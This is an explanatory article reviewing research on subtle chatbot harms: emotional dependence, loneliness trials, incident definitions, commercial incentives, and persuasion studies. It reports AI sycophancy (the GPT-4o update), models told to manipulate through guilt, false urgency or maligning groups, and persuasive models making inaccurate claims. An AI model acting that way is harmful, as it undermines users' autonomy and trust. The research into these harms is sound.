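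Mental health tests have begun to cover less severe problems. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in understanding how models handle everything else. The company says people's conversations about mental health include everyday stress and difficult relationships, and it developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published two weeks later, lists MentalHealthBench among its tests.

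Some evidence suggests that models have improved most where harm is easiest to define. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published tests of 77 model variants from roughly the previous two years, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were much better at responding to an obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut behaviour, such as a user wanting to write a story or play a role involving suicide. This fits the idea that developers train for what they have defined. But obvious crises are also easier to recognize, so one would expect a gap even if developers had worked equally hard on both.

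### What developers and researchers write about

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched two sets of documents for keywords to find out which harms get attention across the field. The first was technical reports, system cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The second was the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine learning and language processing conferences.

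Developers had written about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and their interest in cyberattacks and weapons had grown over the last two years. They paid much less attention to addiction and to deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. The conference papers showed the same pattern. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with cognitive and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling and just two on addiction. One, from 2023, is about when a service should suggest that users take a break. The other, from 2025, argues for regulating highly personalized AI before it becomes "digital heroin".

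The published list of search keywords has three terms for deskilling ("offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation"), so the search could miss a paper about people losing their critical thinking. It has no terms for sycophancy, manipulation or persuasion. The researchers checked the matches in developers' documents by hand, but there were too many conference papers to do the same.

Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true number for 2025 would be only 100, or about 5% of the papers on AI safety.

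The choice of conferences is a more serious limitation. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite two 2025 studies from conferences outside their main search. A survey of critical thinking among office workers appeared at a conference on human-computer interaction, and a study of psychological risks from chatbots appeared at one on fairness and accountability, which they searched separately. So people are studying these harms, but they seldom publish where the engineers who train models are most likely to see the results.

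The developers' documents also predate some recent changes. The latest one for OpenAI is the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, two months before the company announced that emotional reliance would become a standard test. The latest one for Anthropic is from May 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion of a harm as "consideration" of it, whether or not the developer acted on it, so their results are little guide to how much work went into each harm.

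In their October 2025 review of AI ethics measures, Rismani and colleagues found that about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. More than half examined the model, and only a quarter examined the interaction between a system and its users. Many researchers took their measurements at a single point in time. The few measures that were tracked over time mostly concerned energy use and carbon emissions, and no paper discussed using its measure for long-term monitoring.

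The review's main database search covered papers up to August 2023, so it mostly predates the use of chatbots for personal advice. Some of the older measures could still be useful, such as the acceptance rate, which is the share of an AI system's suggestions that a user follows. A single measurement of Ruth's rate would reveal little, because a high rate might only mean that the advice was good. A steady rise from spring to autumn would be more informative, especially if it continued when the advice was bad.

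### What counts as an incident

Regulators and researchers also learn about harm from reports of incidents after a product's release, and here too the definition determines what they hear about. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
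- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is fairly broad about causation, since "indirectly" could cover a suicide after months of chatbot conversations. It is narrower about which results count as harm. Discrimination can count without any injury, but only if it breaches a legal obligation, and dependence on a chatbot would probably not count if the person stays healthy.

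The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses broader categories in its 2023 framework for classifying AI harms. The framework separates tangible harms, which people can observe and verify, from intangible ones, which they can't observe directly. A physical injury or financial loss is tangible, while psychological harm or a violation of privacy is intangible. The framework also includes harms that might happen but haven't yet.

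The difference comes partly from what the records are for. Companies have a legal duty to report serious incidents, so a vague definition could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and expose companies to penalties they could not foresee. Adding an intangible harm to a research database has neither effect.

Even CSET's framework requires someone identifiable who experienced the harm, and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behaviour. Both are hard to establish when the harm is diffuse. After the GPT-4o update, for example, some users presumably made slightly worse decisions because the model had encouraged them, but most would never have known it. The update is much easier to identify. If researchers recorded changes to widely used models as possible incidents, they could look for effects across the whole population of users without first finding a victim.

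### Commercial incentives as a rival explanation

Companies may simply neglect harms that are good for business, in which case definitions have little to do with these gaps. People may use a chatbot more if it flatters them, and a company has little commercial reason to encourage them to use it less.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes for the gaps they found, though they say that the list is "heavily based on our perception":

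- **Regulation.** Companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers.
- **Commercial interest.** They fix problems that would make customers uncomfortable or distrustful.
- **Tangibility.** A tester can see a violent image or an insult, but not the early stages of addiction.
- **Easy progress.** Researchers choose problems on which they can expect quick results.
- **Industry influence.** Companies have most of the money, computing power and talent, so academics tend to study what companies study.

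Tangibility and easy progress fit the view that harms go untested because they are hard to define and measure, while commercial interest and industry influence fit the rival view. Regulation could fit either, since a law both defines a harm and makes it expensive to ignore. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply without intent, so Chalkidis and Søgaard go too far in saying that addiction falls outside the Act because companies do not intend to manipulate users subliminally.

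The GPT-4o episode is partly evidence for the incentive explanation. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and people who understood the risk, but it had not built a test for it. The evidence for release came from users' approval, and the A/B tests also tracked how much people used the model. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent. Even if that is sincere, managers will tend to choose models that hold people's attention if they treat heavier use as a good sign when they decide on a release.

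In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that, among other restrictions, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that this shows OpenAI knows how to remove harmful features and leaves them in for adults because they are profitable.

If OpenAI can define a behaviour well enough to forbid it for teenagers, the lack of a definition does not explain why its rules for adults are looser. But the rest of this argument does not follow, because there are other reasons to treat adults differently. Many countries ban the sale of alcohol to teenagers but let adults decide for themselves, and some adults want a chatbot that acts like a friend.

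Other evidence fits the incentive explanation less well. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be strict about hallucinations, because users dislike false answers, and it had ways to measure them. Yet in spring 2025 it mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, not to block releases. The most likely reason is that OpenAI thought of safety mainly as preventing malicious use, and hallucinations are not malicious use. But delaying a release is expensive, so commercial pressure may also have played some part.

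Companies have also acted against behaviour that users seemed to like. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, and Anthropic trained Claude to stand firm when users pressed it to agree. This may have been in their commercial interest too. People who notice that a chatbot praises everything have less reason to trust it, and bad publicity can drive customers away. Companies can therefore have an incentive to fix a harm as well as to ignore it, so the incentive explanation is hard to refute. It is most plausible for harms that users enjoy and do not notice.

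Few academic papers study harms such as deskilling. A simple explanation is that these studies need human volunteers and months of follow-up, whereas a machine learning researcher can finish a paper on offensive language with a set of prompts and a grader. Industry influence might also account for some of the shortage, although most academics don't sell chatbots.

The best way to separate the two explanations would be to give a developer a good test for a harm that users enjoy, change nothing else, and see whether the test affects its releases. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance in 2025, but this doesn't separate the explanations, because the Raines' lawsuit changed the company's incentives at about the same time.

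A clear definition of a harm and a score for it are evidently not enough to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower self-harm score, and self-harm is about as well defined as any harm in the field.

Both explanations are probably right, but about different steps. The lack of a test explains why the people deciding on the April update had only a few colleagues' unease to weigh against the A/B results. Incentives better explain why tests for harms that users enjoy are slow to appear, and why a bad score may not delay a release. If so, better benchmarks should be enough to reduce many harms that users dislike. For sycophancy and emotional dependence, which users can enjoy, someone outside the company may also need to see the scores and be able to make the company face consequences for bad ones.

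## Evidence on emotional dependence

Many people without a mental illness now use chatbots for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. It is less clear whether this makes people lonelier or leaves them unable to do without the chatbot.

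Estimates of how many chatbot users are dependent differ by a factor of about 500. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of emotional reliance in a given week. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which a questionnaire found light to moderate dependence in 76%. The figures differ so much mainly because OpenAI looked for a pronounced form of attachment in people's messages, while the questionnaire also counted light dependence. Neither figure shows whether these people would be better off without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with others.

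### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine conditions. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

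The assigned condition made little difference. The researchers first reported that voice users were somewhat less lonely and dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. In a later version of the paper, they found no statistically significant effect of any condition. With nine conditions and four outcomes, a few small differences are likely to appear by chance.

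The amount of time people chose to spend with the chatbot was a much better predictor. Whatever their condition, participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this result is no better evidence of causation than a survey would be, although news reports often present it as the trial's main finding. Suppose a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night, and by the fourth week he is lonelier than when the trial began. The break-up could explain both his heavy use and his loneliness, even if the chatbot helped him. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start would not rule this out, because he wasn't lonely then.

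Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

### Relief after a conversation, and weeks later

Experiments with other comparison groups have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after one session with a companion app. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than it did after watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the conversation would help. In another experiment, the researchers compared an empathetic chatbot with two that showed no empathy, and concluded that the relief came mostly from feeling heard.

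De Freitas and colleagues also ran a one-week study with a control group. The companion reduced loneliness throughout the week, with the largest drop on the first day. A week is short, though, and people who feel better right after a conversation could be just as lonely a month later.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students at the university. Each student had one daily task: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

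The comparison with a human was not entirely even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend outside the experiment, though that is arguably an advantage of talking to people rather than a flaw in the design. The comparison with the journal is more relevant as evidence of harm, and it showed that two weeks of daily chatting with the chatbot did not make students lonelier.

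*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a similar result. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day using a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, they found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

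Some evidence points to longer-lasting benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika users also had less social anxiety. But participants knew whether they were using Replika and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain some of the difference.

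The largest benefits may go to a minority of users. The review of AI companions as attachment targets cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. This is self-reported, and nobody knows what they would have done without the app. A developer who made companions colder to prevent dependence would still have to consider what these users might lose.

None of these experiments found that light use made people lonelier on average than journaling, playing word games or having access to counselling. But participants spent only minutes a day on it, and the people clinicians worry about often spend hours.

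### A year of surveys

In longer studies, people decide for themselves how much to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in March 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% of participants were using chatbots socially at each survey.

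The study suggests a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. An increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness four months later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection on that measure.

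These results may be compatible. The broader measure is more stable, so it may respond too slowly to detect a change within four months, and someone can feel more isolated without losing any friends. But a passing mood is more likely to affect the answer to a single question. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution about strong conclusions.

Following people over time rules out the simplest objection, that chatbot users were lonelier to begin with, but something else during the year could still have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. The researchers checked for life events such as a bereavement or a move, but this may miss gradual changes such as a friendship slowly fading.

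Two other observational studies found a similar association and have similar problems. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports on a study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people who had few friends and used chatbots for companionship had poor wellbeing. Having few friends is a risk factor for poor wellbeing, so they might have had it anyway. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched people who had posted online about using an AI companion with similar people who hadn't, and compared their posts from the year before and the year after. The companion users expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards, but they also wrote more about other people. Matching can only account for differences the researchers can observe, and it may miss that someone installed a companion app just as their life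 started to go wrong.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that researches AI risks), avoided self-selection by controlling how warm the chatbot was. They asked whether people can come to want an AI's company more while enjoying it less. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "wanting" from "liking" because a person can do one without the other. A gambler, for example, may feel a strong urge to play long after it has stopped being fun.

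Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have had personal experiences and showing an interest in the user as a friend. To vary the strength of this behaviour, they multiplied the vector by a number between −1 and +1 and added the result to the model's internal numbers while it wrote its replies. At +1 the model was extremely friendly, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

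In the main trial, the 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, with a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first seven outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

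| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Yes |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Yes |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Yes |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Yes |
| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.7 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | No |
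| Social health | +0.04 SD | No |

The friendly versions became less appealing with time. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the month, participants also felt less understood by the model, and this decline was steeper with the friendly versions. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it did so faster with the friendly versions. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, this is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause ordinary people to become more attached to it.

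Most of that increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. People are often a little sad when a daily activity ends, such as watching a television series.

In a test that did not rely on questionnaires, the researchers let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. In a second trial, 1,506 people talked to a model once and returned a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 28%, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Within the main trial, overall goodbye rates did not differ significantly between friendly and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

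The researchers also classified participants by how their wanting and liking changed. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they call a signal of "dependency formation". That is lower than the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. As described, the pattern also depends only on the direction of the changes, so a person can fit it without being seriously dependent on anything.

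The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. With a friendly model and emotional topics combined, it was one extra person for every 11.

None of this affected participants' health much. The estimated effect of a friendly model on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 SD). This rules out a large average effect over a month, but not serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users got worse by 1 SD and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, too little for this trial to detect.

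The topic of conversation had a slightly clearer effect. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the emotional conversations may not have done any damage. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better.

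Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, and people found the most effusive version off-putting. Among 100 commercial and open models scored on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and models had been getting friendlier since 2023. A developer who makes a typical model a little warmer may therefore be moving it toward the setting that produces the most attachment. A developer who asks for users' opinions after one conversation would also overestimate how much those users will like that warmth a month later.

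The trial compared friendly models with deliberately cold ones, so some of the differences may reflect how unpleasant the cold ones were. It also measured only whether people intended to seek AI companionship, not whether they later did.

### Grief after an update

People can lose a chatbot they depend on when the company changes it, even if they never stop using it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes by De Freitas and his colleagues. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

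The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

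Given the timing, the updates very likely caused the change in mood. It is harder to say how many people were badly affected, because the researchers counted posts and one person can write dozens. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are also likely to be unusually keen users. As De Freitas acknowledges, writing "I'm depressed" is not a diagnosis, and some of the anger may have been ordinary annoyance at a product getting worse.

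Grief is also poor evidence that the attachment was bad for people. People grieve for friends and pets too, and that doesn't show they would have been better off without them. De Freitas similarly writes that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He sees a risk in users becoming vulnerable to a company's decisions. Unlike a friend who leaves, a company can end thousands of these relationships at once.

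This vulnerability complicates efforts to reduce dependence. Replika was responding to a regulator's concerns about children, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor. Both changes had a good purpose but hurt some of the most attached users. The ChatGPT reaction was milder, perhaps because OpenAI had announced the update in advance. However, Replika users also had more intimate relationships to lose, so the comparison can't show how much the warning helped.

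### No diagnosis, or no harm?

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They see a wide spectrum of involvement instead.

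In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular figure whom someone seeks out in distress, misses when apart, and relies on as a secure base for facing the world. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured matches one part of this definition, but a person can be sad to see something end without relying on it as a secure base. The criteria for addiction usually include loss of control and continued use despite serious damage to the person's life.

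In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", partly because there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impaired functioning. Questionnaires can easily create the impression of an addiction. If researchers replace "gambling" with "ChatGPT" in a gambling questionnaire, a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day, thinks about it in the evening and would be annoyed to lose it may get a high score, though she would get a similar score if the questions were about her laptop.

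Researchers also blur the line between attachment and addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, includes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find difficult to stop. Under that definition, researchers can mistake evidence of a strong bond for evidence of a disorder.

The weakness of the research also supports the sceptics. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) examined 22 empirical papers on engagement with and dependence on conversational AI. Yan graded them alone, rating 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Most of the papers surveyed people only once, so they could not show whether chatbot use came before the problems.

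The sceptics make two claims, which have different implications for harm. The first is that these bonds do not fit the definitions of attachment or addiction. This is almost no evidence about harm, because people can be attached to someone who is good for them, and can drift away from their friends without being attached or addicted to anything. Even if the 12 studies had shown true attachment, they would not have settled whether the users were worse off.

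The second claim, that there is little evidence of damage to people's lives, does bear on harm, and the experiments mostly support it for light users. Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to a chatbot and found no average decline in their emotional or social health after a month. If those participants didn't lose friends or give up anything they valued, it is hard to say which of their interests the attachment set back. An evaluator who counted every rise in attachment as harm would therefore overcount.

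There is little evidence that heavy users are harmed, mostly because few studies could have detected it. Heavy use is fairly consistently associated with loneliness, but nobody has shown which causes which. The review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is a good reason not to tell these users that they have a disorder, but it doesn't justify assuming that they are fine.

Better measures would separate attachment to an AI from the harm it does. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a 15-item scale that two researchers developed with 1,259 participants. One part measures emotional closeness to an AI, and another measures how far it replaces human contact. Ruth, the invented user who takes her decisions to a chatbot instead of her friends, would probably score low on closeness and high on replacement. There is less reason to worry about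 a housebound man who adores his AI companion but still phones his sister every day, and he would score high on closeness and low on replacement.

The editorial also proposes looking at how well people adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. Missing an old model for a week is an understandable reaction to a loss, but someone who still can't work or sleep three months later has a problem, even if there is no formal diagnosis for it. Nobody has yet shown that difficulty adapting predicts lasting distress better than a general measure of dependence does.

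Researchers can't ethically assign people to talk to a chatbot for four hours a day, but they could recruit people who already do and pay a randomly chosen half to cut back. Economists have run similar experiments by paying people to leave Facebook. If the people who cut back became less lonely than the others, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than a correlation. The study would have to run well beyond the first few weeks, because the reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates suggest that some participants would feel worse at first.

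## Evidence on manipulation

A chatbot can manipulate someone in a single conversation, even if the person feels no attachment to it. Manipulation is hard to measure because one conversation can mix honest arguments, tricks and mistakes, and a questionnaire at the end shows only whether the person changed their mind.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion covers any attempt to influence what someone believes or does. In the framework that Akbulut and colleagues use, rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these withstand the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

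Suppose an insurer uses a chatbot to persuade customers to have their blood pressure checked. The chatbot could tell Tom, a customer, that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, which is true and relevant. It could tell him that a man who loved his children would have gone already, which is manipulation through guilt. Or it could make up a neighbour who skipped the test and died, which is deception.

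Suppose the story about the neighbour works, and the test catches a problem early. Tom has lost nothing, but he can still complain that the insurer did not let him decide for himself, because it gave him a false reason. He was also lucky that the insurer wanted something good for him, since the same story could have sold him a useless supplement. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation harmful *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a lie that keeps a child away from a cliff may be justified.

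Tom has also suffered a harm in Feinberg's sense, a setback to his interests, if he has a stake in making up his own mind. If he doesn't care what got him to the clinic, the insurer wronged him but did not harm him in this sense.

These categories are harder to apply to real conversations. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer is appealing to fear, but she is telling the truth. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so whoever grades the message has to know how big the danger is. Influence can also do damage without manipulation. Ruth, the invented user who lets a chatbot make her decisions, may get honest reasons every time she asks for its advice.

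### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The studies had 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk.

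About a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to manipulate them (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model given only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). The rest read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

Afterwards, participants chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also donate a small bonus to a campaign, invest it, or trade it for a trial of the supplement.

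The table gives the share of participants who did each thing. "Changed sides" counts only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. "Became more certain" counts people who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
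|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Became more certain | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Became more certain | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| **Health:** changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
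| Became more certain | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the model told to manipulate as with the cards. They were 2.1 times as high in policy and 1.4 times as high in health. Odds ratios can make effects sound bigger than they are. The study's largest odds ratio, 4.8, corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49%, slightly less than a tripling.

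The model was most effective in finance, but some of that effect may have come from participants learning. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people engage with the technical details better than cards did. In health, fewer people became more certain after talking to the model given only a goal than after reading the cards. Participants found that model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

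Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although fewer became more certain of their views. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to become more certain and to donate. But these comparisons pool the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they may reflect how willing people in each country were to sign a petition or give up a bonus rather than how easily the model could manipulate them.

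No participant in these studies suffered anything close to the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act requires for its ban on manipulation. The researchers deliberately set a lower threshold because they could not ethically do serious harm to volunteers. Anyone who wants to know about serious harm therefore has to extrapolate from the results. People who will gamble a dollar that a researcher has just given them may be much more careful with their savings, but a real manipulator could also spend months trying to influence them.

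### Tactics and success

To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning a group. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the model given only a goal.

The first model used these tactics more than three times as often, yet it did not get significantly more people to change sides on policy (49% against 46%). The two groups' experiences differed less than the rates suggest. If tactics occurred at random, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one about 84% of the time in the first group and 37% in the second. Even so, the difference in outcomes would probably be clearer if the tactics were the main reason people changed sides. On health, instructing the model to manipulate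 did make it more persuasive, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

In the same study, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already refusing to change their mind.

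The counts are uncertain. The judging model was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a harder set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of the harder cases, experts agreed with the model more than with laypeople, but their agreement with it was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Developers have to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often it succeeds in changing people's minds, because the two are not strongly linked and the model's messages alone are not enough to estimate its effect. Trying to manipulate people wrongs them even when the attempt fails. A model that rarely tries may still change many people's minds.

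### Chatbots and voters

Two large projects from 2025 measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions by fair or unfair means. The larger, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that a model with every feature that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

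A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change. At that rate, an initial 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on elections, where people's opinions are often more settled. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots influenced the candidate's opponents more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris.

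News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one participant in ten there changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the US. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

A campaign might not get the same results. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, people can close the chat, and they also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments with a chatbot.

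However, the newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from early 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares newer AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and finds the AI more persuasive.

### Facts, and claims that sound like facts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue around people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

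The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A typical conversation therefore contained about ten inaccurate claims. Training can have the same effect. When the researchers used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, open models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

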